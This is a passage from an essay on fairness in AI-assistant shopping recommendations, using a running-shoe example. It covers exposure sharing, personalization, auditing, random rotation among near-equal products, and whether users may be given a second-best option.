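Most of these methods start with a fixed list of candidates and a score for each. An assistant has no such list until it searches, and a slightly different search can produce a different one. If the search misses a shoe, a running account records no relevance for it, so the shoe gets no extra exposure later. The many small brands that an assistant's search never finds would be left out in this way. Gong and colleagues' reordering gave products with no earlier exposure 1.4 percentage points more of the top places for CDs, but no more for computer games, and they concluded that reordering can't promote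 products that aren't among the candidates.

Merit also depends on who is asking, which can make exposure easier to share. Suppose half of users run on roads and half on trails. Shoe A suits 95% of road runners and 65% of trail runners, or 80% overall. Shoe C suits 61% of road runners and 95% of trail runners, or 78% overall. An assistant that doesn't ask where users run would name A every time. One that asks can name A to road runners and C to trail runners, so each shoe gets half the exposure and the share of users who get a suitable shoe rises from 80% to 95%. Asking can also concentrate exposure if it shows that one shoe is best for nearly everyone.

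However, personal answers make fairness harder to check. On a public results page, a seller can compare its position with a rival's. An assistant's conversations are private, and it may have recommended a particular shoe because the user mentioned an injury. The operator could keep an account of each supplier's exposure using only daily totals, without storing the conversations. But suppliers would have to trust the operator's relevance scores, and an operator that wanted to favour a partner could raise the partner's score without breaking the fairness rule. An independent auditor with access to the scores could check for this, while outsiders could only test the assistant with invented users.

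When an agent makes a purchase, it picks one product, so exposure can only be spread across purchases. Rotating among the five near-equal shoes lowers average relevance from 0.80 to 0.78, or 2.5%, so the average loss is still small. But someone who buys one pair of running shoes a year gets a single draw, which may be below average, whereas a user who reads many news answers gets close to the average. Sellers' shares also even out only over many purchases, so a shop due one sale in 4,000 could close before it gets one.

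### May a user be given the second-best option?

Someone who asks for the best shoe and gets E instead of A has a 76% chance of a suitable shoe instead of 80%, so about four fewer people in every 100 end up with a shoe that suits them. Keeping E's maker in business benefits all shoe buyers, but those four people lose out without having agreed to it.

A defender of rotation could reply that the lottery treats users equally, since everyone faces the same odds, and that frequent users will gain more from competition than they lose on a few purchases. This is a reasonable argument for a tax or a public subsidy, which voters can approve or reject. It is weaker for an assistant that presents its choice as advice, because an adviser can hardly recommend a product it knows is worse for the client.

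In practice, an assistant rarely knows this, because the gap between two products is often smaller than the error in their scores. With a quality floor based on that margin of error, the assistant could rotate among the near-equal shoes but not include the shoe that suits only 30% of people. The floor should be much stricter for a medicine or a pension, where a small difference in quality can matter a great deal.

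The assistant could also tell the user how it chose, for example by saying that five shoes suit about the same number of people and that it picked two at random. It could then offer to list the rest or sort them by score. Users who care about differences as small as a percentage point could ask for the sorted list.
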